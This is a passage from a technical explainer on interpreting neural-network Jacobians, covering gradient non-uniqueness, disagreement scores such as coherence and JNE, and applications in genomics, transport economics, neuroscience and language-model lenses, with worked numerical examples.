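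Howard and colleagues consider this unlikely to cause problems, because a separate analysis found that water vapour at those heights contributed almost nothing to the predictions. However, an input that barely varies will contribute little whatever its slope. The argument is therefore stronger for prediction than for correcting a forecast. When correcting a forecast, a slope that is too large could lead to changes in the wrong part of the atmosphere, unless the forecasting system separately limits changes there.

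Training can supply the missing information where a physical model is available. *Efficient Neural-Network-Based High-Resolution Radiative Transfer for CO₂ Retrieval* (2026) penalises errors in a network's Jacobian as well as in its outputs. The reference Jacobian comes from finite differences on the physical model. The network has 20 inputs and 7,499 outputs, so computing its own Jacobian takes less computation with forward-mode automatic differentiation than with reverse mode.

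### DNA letters

In genomics, the undetermined direction is known exactly. Programmers usually represent each letter of a DNA sequence by four numbers, one for each possible letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). Because the four numbers always sum to 1, all valid inputs lie on a simplex, a three-dimensional slice of four-dimensional space. The data never vary in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which leads off the simplex.

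*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes the slope in this direction by subtracting the average of the four slopes at each position from each of them. Suppose the slopes for A, C, G and T are (5, 3, 3, 1). Their average is 3, so the corrected slopes are (2, 0, 0, −2). If the letter is C, gradient times input gives it a score of 3 before the correction and 0 afterwards.

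The correction doesn't alter any comparison between letters. Replacing A with T changes the input by (−1, 0, 0, 1), and the predicted change in the output is −4 with either set of slopes. Adding the same number to all four slopes can't affect such a prediction, because the changes in the input sum to zero.

To test whether this correction improves explanations, Majdandzic and colleagues used an existing dataset of 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. The sequences were built with known patterns, which show which letters should matter. They trained each of four network designs 50 times, starting from different random weights. The correction consistently brought saliency maps closer to the truth by several measures of similarity. It also improved integrated gradients and two other gradient methods.

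They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position, in networks trained on the artificial sequences and on real data about where proteins bind to DNA. The angle is about 65 degrees for the slopes (5, 3, 3, 1). The table compares the shares they found with those we would expect if each gradient pointed in a random direction in four dimensions.

| Angle from the simplex | Share of positions found | Share expected from random directions |
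|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues describe the learned functions as largely aligned with the simplex. The comparison suggests this alignment is no stronger than chance, because a random direction in four dimensions usually lies fairly close to a three-dimensional slice. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to larger off-simplex gradients. This fits the linear example, in which the slope left undetermined by the data depended only on the starting weights.

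The correction is exact for this source of noise but has no effect on others, such as real irregularities in the learned function between valid sequences. Methods that replace one letter with another and rerun the network do not need the correction, because they test only valid sequences.

### Travel choices and retraining

The slopes can also vary between networks in directions that the data cover, if the data are sparse or noisy. Transport economists use such slopes to estimate how people would respond to a new toll or a faster train. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, trained networks on a survey in Singapore in which 2,073 people made 8,418 choices between walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. Twenty-five variables, such as income, cost and travel time, described each choice.

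They trained the same network design 100 times on the same data with the same settings, so the networks differed only because of randomness in training. To compare them, they varied the cost of driving and held every other variable at its average. Three of the networks predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of the test choices correctly, but their curves of driving probability against cost were very different. In the first, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the third, the probability started to rise steeply when the cost passed $25, where the survey had few examples.

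Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which measure the percentage change in a choice's probability when an input rises by 1%.

| Choice and input | Average elasticity over 100 trainings | Standard deviation between trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, cost of driving | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Driving, time in the car | −3.2 | 7.4 |
| Public transport, fare | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Public transport, waiting time | −2.5 | 8.9 |

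The average elasticities are all negative, as expected, since higher costs and longer times should make a choice less popular. But the standard deviations are two to four times the size of the averages. If the elasticities followed a bell curve, about a third of the networks would predict that raising the cost of driving makes people drive more, and an economist who trained only one network could not see this variation.

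The predicted market shares were much more stable. The average predicted share for driving was 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across training runs, and the true share was 44.5%. Training directly rewards accurate probabilities, and errors for different people can cancel in the total, but neither applies to an individual's slope.

Some economic quantities make the problem worse because they divide one slope by another. The value of travel time, the money a person would give up to save an hour, is the slope for time divided by the slope for cost. If these slopes are −6 per hour and −0.3 per pound, the value is £20 an hour. If another network has the same time slope but a cost slope of −0.03, the value is £200 an hour. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that several neural networks had median values of time close to those of standard economic models,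 but their standard deviations were large and their means were far from their medians, which indicates some extreme values. The calculation already excluded people whose time or cost slope had the wrong sign, and the share of people who remained varied considerably between models.

*DeepLogit* (2025) found wrong signs when it varied one attribute of a route at a time for 1,000 pairs of origins and destinations. For trips under 40 minutes, two of its networks predicted that a longer ride would make a route more attractive, and four predicted the same for longer walks when the walk was under 15 minutes. The signs may be wrong because varying one attribute alone may produce routes unlike those in the data, where travel time, fare and transfers tend to change together. The networks may also have learned a misleading pattern from real routes.

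Averaging over many trainings makes the slopes more stable. Other researchers use economic knowledge to restrict the slopes. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024), which shares its main title with the Singapore paper, regularises the gradients during training so that demand tends to fall as costs rise. The model in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) falls back on simpler economic assumptions when the data don't support a more complicated pattern. Both approaches can produce more plausible slopes, but partly because of the assumptions, so the slopes are weaker evidence for those assumptions.

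### An average Jacobian isn't unique either

Averaging the Jacobian over many inputs does not, in general, remove the undetermined part. The functions f = x₁ and g = x₁(x₁² + x₂²) have the same output at every data point on the circle, but the Jacobian averaged evenly around the circle is (1, 0) for f and (2, 0) for g.

| | Tangent part of the average | Off-manifold part | Average Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
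| f | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| g | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (2, 0) |

We get the tangent part by projecting the Jacobian at each point onto the tangent direction there and then averaging. This average depends only on the function's outputs on the manifold, the manifold's shape, and how the data are spread over it. For the evenly covered circle, the tangent part equals the average of the output times the position, which is (0.5, 0) for both functions.

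In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) proved a general theorem about the off-manifold part of the Jacobian. They were studying the Jacobian lens, so their data are a language model's intermediate activations instead of its inputs. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, that the function is smooth, and that its Jacobian has a finite average.

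Let K be the set of directions that are tangent to the manifold at almost every data point. For any matrix B that maps every direction in K to zero, another smooth function has the same outputs as the original on the manifold, but its average Jacobian differs by exactly B.

In the example with two identical lengths, the data lie on a straight line, so K consists of the multiples of (1, 1). B can therefore be any multiple of (1, −1), including the difference of (98, −98) between the first and third models. On the circle, no direction is tangent everywhere, so K contains only zero and B can be anything. Functions with the same outputs on the circle can therefore have any average Jacobian. A direction has a fixed average slope only if it is tangent to the manifold almost everywhere, because wherever it is not tangent, the slope can change without affecting the outputs on the data.

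The theorem assumes that the activations lie exactly on a surface. If they form a thin cloud instead, the data constrain the off-manifold slopes weakly, as they do with strongly correlated inputs. The theorem also guarantees only that another smooth function exists, and a transformer of a given size may be unable to compute it. Even so, in trained networks as well as in theory, an explanation that relies on off-manifold slopes can change while the model's outputs stay practically the same.

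### Why the undetermined slopes still carry information

These slopes aren't arbitrary, even though the data don't determine them. A network uses the same weights for every input, so its off-manifold slopes can't vary independently of its outputs on the data. Mackey and colleagues add that optimisation tends to favour some solutions over others, and that explicit penalties narrow the range further, as the penalty on large weights did in the linear example.

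They tested how much useful information the off-manifold slopes of three language models contain. They used prompts for which a model probably has to represent an unstated word, such as the intermediate step in a two-step factual question. A good lens should rank that word near the top of the vocabulary.

They first removed the off-manifold part of each activation and applied the ordinary lens to what remained. The table shows the median rank of the expected word (lower is better), averaged over six sets of prompts.

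| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part only | Off-manifold part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

The tangent part of the activations gave better ranks than the whole activations, but in OLMo the expected word appeared in the top ten less often. Removing the off-manifold part of each Jacobian before averaging made the lens substantially worse, although Mackey and colleagues had expected an improvement because of the activation result. Much of the lens's explanatory power came from the off-manifold slopes.

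The circle suggests how these two seemingly conflicting results can both be true. The direction (1, 0) is off-manifold at the point (1, 0) and tangent at (0, 1). An average Jacobian can therefore take a slope from an off-manifold direction at one input and apply it to the tangent part of an activation at another. Also, in later layers, where most of the expected words appeared, the tangent slopes remained large at individual inputs but cancelled one another more in the average.

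Some of the tangent lens's poor performance may be due to measurement error. Nobody knows the exact manifold of a language model's activations, so Mackey and colleagues had to estimate the tangent directions. They took the 128 nearest neighbours of each token's embedding and used the earlier layers' Jacobians to calculate how small changes among those neighbours would move the activation. This method recovered the correct directions almost perfectly in a small network whose structure they knew. In OLMo, however, the estimated directions had little in common with those from a second method based on neighbouring activations, and the researchers suspect the estimate was poor. In Qwen, the tangent lens was still improving noticeably as they averaged over more text.

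## How is disagreement between Jacobians measured?

A disagreement score reduces a set of Jacobians to one number, so it always leaves out some differences. Some scores depend on the size of the slopes and others only on their direction, so the same set of Jacobians can look consistent on one score and contradictory on another.

### Coherence

If a model has the same Jacobian at every input, the average Jacobian is as large as each individual one. If the Jacobians differ, they partly cancel and the average is smaller. Coherence measures how much smaller:

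coherence = ‖J̄‖² / mean of ‖J‖²,

where J̄ is the average Jacobian and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. It is 1 when all the Jacobians are identical and 0 when they cancel completely.

In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) use this ratio for other gradients, those of a network's error on each training example with respect to its weights. They argue that networks work well on new data when these gradients agree, because each training step then helps many examples at once. The algebra is the same for any set of vectors or matrices. Mackey and colleagues used the ratio on language models to measure how much the tangent slopes cancel in later layers.

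To see what coherence leaves out of the average, write each Jacobian as J = J̄ + (J − J̄). Its squared norm is

‖J‖² = ‖J̄‖² + 2⟨J̄, J − J̄⟩ + ‖J − J̄‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The deviations J − J̄ average to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the samples. Dividing what remains by the mean of ‖J‖² gives

1 − coherence = mean of ‖J − J̄‖² / mean of ‖J‖².

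One minus coherence is therefore the share of the squared norm that comes from dispersion. For the four points of the example network:

| Point | Jacobian | Squared norm | Deviation from average | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Average | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 1 |

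The average Jacobian has a squared norm of 1 and the individual Jacobians have a mean squared norm of 2, so the coherence is 0.5. Chatterjee and Zielinski also show that the mean squared distance between two randomly drawn vectors is 2(1 − coherence) times their mean squared norm. At a coherence of 0.5, the difference between two Jacobians is therefore typically as large as a Jacobian itself.

Coherence can also be calculated separately for each input. The slopes for x₁ are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a coherence of 0.67, and the slopes for x₂ are 0, 1, −1 and 0, with a coherence of 0. The overall coherence is the average of the two, weighted by each input's share of the squared norm: 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. This overall value doesn't show that the slopes for x₂ cancel out, leaving no trace of x₂'s effect in the average Jacobian.

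Those weights depend on the units. Multiplying every slope by the same number leaves coherence unchanged, but changing only the units of x₂ from millimetres to centimetres multiplies its slopes by 10 and lowers the coherence from 0.5 to 0.02. Comparing the coherence of two models makes sense only if their inputs and outputs have similar scales.

Coherence can be low because many Jacobians are zero, even if no slopes conflict. Adding zero Jacobians to a set, so that the original set makes up a share p of the total, multiplies the coherence by p. In the example, adding D lowers the coherence from 0.67 to 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. A single ReLU that is active for 10% of inputs has a coherence of 0.1, although its slope is never negative.

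Small samples usually make coherence look too high. A sample of one Jacobian always has a coherence of 1, and m mutually perpendicular Jacobians of any size have a coherence of 1/m. Chatterjee and Zielinski compare coherence with 1/m. In a standard image classifier, the coherence of the training gradients for 50,000 photographs peaked at about 0.0008, which is close to zero but 40 times the value for perpendicular gradients.

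*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the Jacobians by the size of their average. At 2,000 test points, which fell into 1,988 linear regions on average, a trained ReLU network had a coefficient of 0.66. Forcing every unit to stay active, which removes the nonlinearity, reduced the coefficient to zero apart from rounding error. If the spread is the root-mean-square distance from the average Jacobian, a coefficient of 0.66 corresponds to a coherence of about 0.70. The Jacobians would then have had most of their squared norm in common, even though nearly every point had its own linear region.

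### Cosine similarity and singular subspaces

Coherence falls when Jacobians differ in either size or direction. Two gradients with the same direction but lengths of 1 and 100 have a coherence of 0.51. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length have almost the same coherence, 0.50, although they differ completely in which input matters.

Cosine similarity separates these cases because it depends only on direction. It is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In the example, it is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between A and C, and 0 between B and C. It is undefined for D, whose gradient is zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that cosine similarity gives tiny gradients as much weight as large ones. For a saturated model, the average cosine could therefore depend largely on inputs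 where the output barely responds to changes in the input.

When Jacobians have many outputs, researchers often compare only the few directions that each one stretches most. They take the k leading right singular vectors (input directions) or left singular vectors (output directions) of each Jacobian, which span a subspace. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes the calculation for gradient matrices. The vectors from the two matrices form the columns of Q and Q′, and the singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the k principal angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) condenses the angles into an overlap score from 0 to 1, which is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

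If we treat the two ReLU units as separate outputs, the leading input direction is (1, 1) at B and (1, −1) at C, which are 90° apart. At A, both singular values are √2, so there is no leading direction to compare. If we keep two directions, the subspace is the whole plane at every point and all the angles are zero. The result can therefore depend heavily on k, the number of directions kept, especially where the kth and (k+1)th singular values are close.

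For each language model, Ostrow and colleagues used principal angles to compare the 100 leading directions of each of 768 Jacobians with those of the average Jacobian. They report that the average's singular vectors can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. Even a small overlap is informative in a 5,120-dimensional space, because two random 100-dimensional subspaces have an average squared cosine of only 0.02.

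Principal angles don't depend on the sizes of the singular values, on signs, or on which input direction maps to which output direction. For example, J and −J have identical subspaces, even though they lead to opposite advice.

Changing the norm in the coherence ratio also changes what the ratio measures. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute entries, and divides the norm of the average gradient by the average norm of the individual gradients. For the gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), this ratio is 1, its maximum, even though they are perpendicular. It falls below 1 only if an input has a positive slope in one gradient and a negative slope in another, so it measures conflicting signs.

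| Two gradients | Coherence | L1 ratio | Cosine | Principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (100, 0) | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 90° |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0° |
| (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 6° |

The last row is the earlier example of a small slope that changes sign. All four scores indicate near-perfect agreement, and the conflict shows up only in the second input's own coherence, which is 0.

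### JNE, a score for models of the brain

Gao and colleagues proposed JNE to find out which parts of the brain respond nonlinearly to images. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from four people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Their network takes as input 768 image features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

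For each voxel, the Jacobian at one image is a list of 768 slopes. JNE takes four steps:

1. Average each slope over the 1,000 test images.
2. For each image, add up the absolute differences between its 768 slopes and their averages. This sum is the image's L1 deviation, sᵢ.
3. Average the deviations over the images to get s̄.
4. Take the standard deviation of the sᵢ around s̄. This is the JNE.

Suppose three images have the slopes (1, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0). The average is (2, 0), so the deviations are 1, 1 and 2, and the standard deviation of these three deviations is 0.47. For a linear model, every deviation is zero and so is the JNE.

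Gao and colleagues first tested JNE on untrained networks with random weights, 768 inputs and one output. They inserted ReLU, Leaky ReLU, GELU or Swish at an earlier position, a later one, both or neither, and repeated each test with 200 sets of weights. With inputs between −100 and 100, the mean JNE was 0 with no activation function, 0.12 with ReLU at the earlier position, 0.14 with it at the later position and 0.16 with it at both. The other three functions gave values within 0.01 of these. This is unsurprising for GELU and Swish, since their slopes are almost the same as ReLU's when their inputs are far from zero, as most would be at this scale.

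They also checked how many samples JNE needs. They generated random Jacobians, multiplied them all by a factor that followed a sine wave, and compared the JNE with that factor. The correlation was 0.87 with 10 samples and at least 0.99 with 100 or more, so a modest sample is enough. The test also shows that JNE rises when a model's slopes all become larger, even if their variation relative to their size does not increase.

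The usual test for nonlinearity compares how accurately a linear and a nonlinear model predict the same voxel. On the brain data, this test was uninformative because the two models were about equally accurate across most of the brain, each explaining up to 74% of a voxel's variance. Their accuracy scores were least alike in the primary visual cortex (V1) of the main participant, and even there the scores had a correlation of 0.82.

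JNE was lowest in V1, which handles simple features such as edges, higher in the intermediate areas V2 to V4, and highest in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The pattern was similar in all four people, except that one person's JNE was not clearly higher in the intermediate areas than in V1. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that responses become more nonlinear as the brain processes an image further.

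The nonlinear model predicted little better than the linear one, which Gao and colleagues attribute to CLIP having already done much of the nonlinear processing. But if a linear model is enough after that, the data may not determine some of the variation in the network's Jacobians, as in the travel-choice networks that made similar predictions with very different slopes. Training the network several times and checking whether the same voxels have a high JNE each time would help to distinguish this variation from variation that the data do determine.

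Gao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. JNE depends on the network's design and on the images shown, and they have not tested how much it changes with either. fMRI measures blood flow, which also responds nonlinearly, so a high JNE may not come from the neurons. No threshold separates linear voxels from nonlinear ones, so JNE is useful only for comparisons.

The JNE also reflects response gain, which is how strongly a voxel's predicted response changes with the input, so doubling every slope doubles the JNE. This dependence is deliberate, because gain may have a biological meaning. The features and responses were standardised before training. When the slopes were standardised too, the map of the main participant's visual cortex correlated at 0.95 with the original, so gain seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

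### When JNE is zero for a nonlinear model

JNE doesn't increase steadily with the strength of a model's nonlinearity, although Gao and colleagues write that it does. In the example network, the deviations from the average Jacobian are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Each has an L1 norm of 1, so the standard deviation of these norms, which is the JNE, is 0. The network therefore gets the same score as a linear model, even though its four Jacobians are all different.

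The last step causes this. The L1 deviations already measure how far each Jacobian is from the average, so their standard deviation measures how unequal those distances are. If every Jacobian is equally far from the average, the JNE is zero, however large that distance is. This always happens with only two samples, because the average of two Jacobians lies halfway between them.

A single ReLU shows how the score behaves between the extremes. Suppose it is active for a share p of the samples. Its slope is 1 for those samples and 0 for the others, so the average slope is p. The deviation is 1 − p for an active sample and p for an inactive one. The mean deviation is

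p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

and the standard deviation of the deviations is

JNE = |1 − 2p| √(p(1 − p)).

| Share of samples for which the ReLU is active | JNE | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The JNE peaks at 0.25 when the ReLU is active for about 15% of samples, then falls to zero at 50%, where the slope varies most. The mean deviation is largest at 50% and is zero only when the slope never changes. Reporting the mean deviation would take no extra work, since step 3 of the procedure already computes it. Gao and colleagues also tried an ordinary (L2) distance in place of the L1 deviation, but the JNE still falls to zero at 50% because the last step is still a standard deviation.

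The same effect may occur in their test of single activation functions, where JNE appeared to peak at the ReLU's kink. If the 1,001 inputs in the window around the kink were evenly spaced, 500 had a slope of 1 and 501 had a slope of 0, and the formula gives a JNE of only 0.0005. The published graph rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, so even a value this small would appear as a full-height peak.

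In a large network, the deviations are unlikely to be equal, so JNE will rarely be zero. Gao and colleagues show that if the slopes follow a bell curve, JNE is proportional to their standard deviation, which would make it a fair measure of dispersion. But their derivation treats each voxel's Jacobian as a single number. With 768 slopes, JNE also depends on whether the slopes vary together. If each slope has a standard deviation of σ, JNE is about 463σ when they all rise and fall together and about 17σ when they vary independently, because independent deviations largely even out in the sum. The mean deviation is about 613σ in both cases.

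In the brain results, a high JNE could come from a few unusual images instead of from widespread variation. Gao and colleagues also calculated each image's contribution to the squared JNE, (sᵢ − s̄)², and averaged it within 43 groups of similar images. The group averages ranged from 0.015 to 0.095 in one face-selective area, but only from 0.010 to 0.021 in V1. Images of people and faces had especially high values in the areas that respond to faces and bodies. An area that responds strongly to a small share of the images resembles the ReLU that is active for 10% of samples, which has a high JNE but a modest mean deviation. So part of the rise in JNE from V1 to higher areas may reflect how selective those areas are. The mean deviations would show whether overall dispersion also rises.

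A low value for a single image means only that the image's Jacobian is about the typical distance from the average Jacobian, although Gao and colleagues interpret it as a nearly linear response to that image. An image whose Jacobian equals the average has a deviation of zero, so its value is s̄², which can be large.

### Three kinds of change in the auditory cortex

A single score can't show what changes between one Jacobian and the next. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) treated these changes as their main finding and sorted them into types. They recorded from electrodes in the brains of five epilepsy patients as they listened to 30 minutes of stories. Of the 97 electrodes that responded to speech, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior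 temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary.

For each electrode, a trained ReLU network predicts the response from the previous 400 milliseconds of sound, broken down by frequency and time. The Jacobian at each moment shows which frequencies, at which delays, would raise or lower the predicted response. Neuroscientists call such a pattern a receptive field, and in these networks it changes with the sound.

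The nonlinear networks were more accurate than linear models at 87 of the 97 electrodes, so the evidence that the variation describes something real is better here than in the image study. Keshishian and colleagues also trained 20 networks for each electrode, each time leaving out a different twentieth of the training data. They averaged the 20 Jacobians and set a slope to zero unless it had the same sign in at least 19 of the networks. This removes many of the slopes that depend on the particular training run.

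One way to measure how much an electrode's receptive field varies is to put the Jacobian for each moment in its own column of a matrix and add up the matrix's normalised singular values. If the receptive field never changed, all the columns would be the same and only one singular value would be above zero. The average score was 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus and 59.7 in the superior temporal gyrus. Electrodes with higher scores also tended to be those where the network's predictions improved most on the linear model's (correlation 0.66), a kind of support that JNE lacks.

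Looking through the receptive fields, they noticed three kinds of change and devised a measure for each.

| Change | What happens to the receptive field | Measure | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain change | It keeps its pattern but becomes stronger or weaker | Standard deviation of its size over time | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |
| Temporal hold | The same pattern moves to a longer delay at each time step | Longest shift at which realigning the patterns makes them significantly more alike | 10.1 | 15.7 |
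| Shape change | The pattern itself changes | Variety that remains after undoing the shifts | 38.8 | 46.8 |

The difference in gain change was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Temporal hold lets the model keep responding to a brief sound after it has ended, because the receptive field follows the sound back in time. A linear model can't prolong its response this way without blurring the timing of the sound.

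Temporal hold also shows why a general score of disagreement can mislead. Suppose a receptive field has slopes of (1, 0, 0) for three successive delays at one moment and (0, 1, 0) at the next. The cosine similarity is 0 and the coherence is 0.5, as they would be for two unrelated patterns. But the two patterns are identical once we shift the second back by one step. With gain change, by contrast, the cosine similarity stays at 1 even though the model's sensitivity rises and falls.

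After removing the shifts, Keshishian and colleagues grouped each electrode's receptive fields by similarity. At 85% of electrodes, the best number of groups was one, so the network mostly used variations on a single pattern. At the other electrodes, they found up to six groups and could compare the sounds that went with each. Averaging the receptive fields at these electrodes would have merged the different patterns into one that the network might never use.

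Together, the three measures predicted the overall variety of an electrode's receptive fields with a correlation of 0.94. But in the superior temporal gyrus, electrodes with more temporal hold also had more shape change, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the network's accuracy. Since the researchers found the three types by eye, there may be others they didn't look for.

Later studies have used the same approach. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* applies the three categories to individual neurons. *Deep neural networks effectively model neural adaptation to changing background noise* uses the changing receptive fields to study how the auditory cortex adjusts when background noise changes. The networks in that study outperformed linear models most clearly just after such a change, while the cortex was still adapting.

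## What does an average Jacobian mean?

The average Jacobian is the entry-by-entry mean of the per-sample Jacobians. Multiplying it by a small step gives the mean change in the output when that step is added to every input in the dataset. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the entries of the average Jacobian are also the slopes of the linear model that best fits the outputs. But the average may not resemble the Jacobian at any single input, because slopes with opposite signs cancel.

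### The mean effect of a small change

Economists call the mean of one input's slopes its average marginal effect. For the four points of the example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the average Jacobian is (1, 0). If we raise x₁ by 0.1 at every point, the outputs rise by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The mean rise is 0.1, which is the average slope of 1 times 0.1. If we raise x₂ by 0.1, the outputs change by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the mean change is zero.

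The average Jacobian is the right number for questions about totals. For example, an electricity company that wants to know how a slightly warmer year would change Madrid's annual demand needs the average slope for temperature, even though that slope is wrong for both January and July.

The average effect usually differs from the effect on an average case, called the marginal effect at means by Scholbeck and colleagues. In a logistic regression with a coefficient of 1, a person with a probability of 50% has a slope of 0.25 and a person at 99% has a slope of 0.01, so their average marginal effect is 0.13. A person halfway between them on the logit scale has a probability of 91% and a slope of 0.083. In the example network, the mean of the four points is (0.5, 0.5), which lies on a kink, so the network has no single slope there.

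The average also depends on the population. If B appeared three times in the dataset instead of once, the average slope for x₂ would be 0.33 instead of 0, although the model would be the same.

The average Jacobian is useless for a decision tree. A tree's prediction is constant except where it jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every data point, no matter how strongly the prediction depends on the input. Scholbeck and colleagues average forward differences instead, because a large enough step crosses some of the jumps.

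### The best straight-line fit

We can also summarise a model by fitting a straight line to its outputs with least squares. With one input x, the slope of that line is the covariance of f(x) and x divided by the variance of x. This formula involves no derivatives.

The function f(x) = x³ has slope 3x². If x has a standard normal distribution, the mean of x² is 1 and the mean of x⁴ is 3. The average slope is 3 × 1 = 3, and the least-squares slope is 3 / 1 = 3. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the mean of x² is 1/3 and the mean of x⁴ is 1/5. The average slope is 3 × (1/3) = 1, but the least-squares slope is (1/5) / (1/3) = 0.6.

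The agreement in the normal case follows from an identity that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use it to interpret the Jacobian lens. The proof is an integration by parts. If p(x) is the probability density of x, then

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = [f(x) p(x)] − ∫ f(x) p′(x) dx,

where E stands for the mean and the square brackets for the difference between the two ends of the range. A normal density shrinks so quickly that f(x)p(x) goes to zero at both ends unless f grows extremely fast, so the bracket disappears. Writing s(x) = p′(x)/p(x), which statisticians call the score, leaves

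E[f′(x)] = −E[f(x) s(x)].

The score is the slope of the logarithm of the density. For a standard normal distribution, that logarithm is −x²/2 plus a constant, so s(x) = −x and the average slope is E[f(x)x]. This is also the least-squares slope, because x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For several normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the same steps give

J̄ = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹,

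which is the matrix of least-squares slopes.

An auditor without access to gradients can use this result to estimate a model's average Jacobian over a normal distribution. The auditor draws inputs from that distribution, queries the model and runs a linear regression of the outputs on the inputs. The same method estimates the average over Gaussian noise added to a single input. It doesn't give the average over real data unless the data are normal too.

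### When the inputs aren't normal

Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between the two kinds of slope. They write the score as the one a normal distribution with the same mean μ and covariance Σ would have, plus a remainder r(x):

s(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − μ) + r(x).

Substituting this into Stein's identity gives

least-squares slopes − J̄ = E[(f(x) − E[f(x)]) r(x)ᵀ].

The remainder is zero only for normal inputs. The gap is also zero for a linear model with any inputs, because both kinds of slope then equal the model's coefficients.

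Suppose x has the density ½e^(−|x|), which produces extreme values more often than a normal density does. The variance is 2 and the score is −1 for positive x and 1 for negative x, so r(x) is x/2 minus the sign of x. For f(x) = x³, the formula gives E[x⁴]/2 − E[|x|³] = 12 − 6 = 6.

| Distribution of x | Average slope of x³ | Least-squares slope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
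| Standard normal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two-sided exponential | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The formula needs an extra term for the uniform distribution. The density is flat, so the score is zero, and r(x) = 3x because the variance is 1/3. Without the extra term, the formula gives a gap of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, which has the wrong sign. The missing term is the boundary term from the integration by parts, which Yan and colleagues assume is zero. The uniform density is still ½ at both ends of its range, so the boundary term is 1 × ½ − (−1) × ½ = 1. Subtracting it gives the correct gap of −0.4. The same problem can arise with any input that has hard limits and often reaches them, such as a percentage or the brightness of a pixel.

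The gap arises because the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the local slopes, and its weights can differ from those of the average Jacobian. For the uniform distribution, the least-squares weight at x is 0.75(1 − x²), which falls to zero at the edges, whereas the average Jacobian weights every point equally. Since x³ is steepest at the edges, its least-squares slope is smaller than its average Jacobian. For the two-sided exponential, least squares gives extra weight to the extremes, so its slope is larger. For normal inputs, the two sets of weights are identical.

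Using the average Jacobian as a predictor can therefore add considerable error. On the uniform data, a line through the origin with the average slope of 1 has a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.023 for the best line. Yan and colleagues calculate the total error by adding the squared gap between the slopes to the error of the best line. That is correct only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Otherwise, the calculation must weight the squared gap by the covariance of the inputs. Here that gives 0.16 × 1/3 = 0.053, which matches the difference between the two errors.

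Even where the slopes agree, a straight line may summarize the function poorly. For standard normal x, the best-fitting line explains only 60% of the variance of x³.

Ostrow and colleagues object to applying the normal case to language models, because a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The exponential example supports this objection, since its least-squares slope is twice the average slope even though its tails are much milder than those of the activations.

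### What averaging cancels

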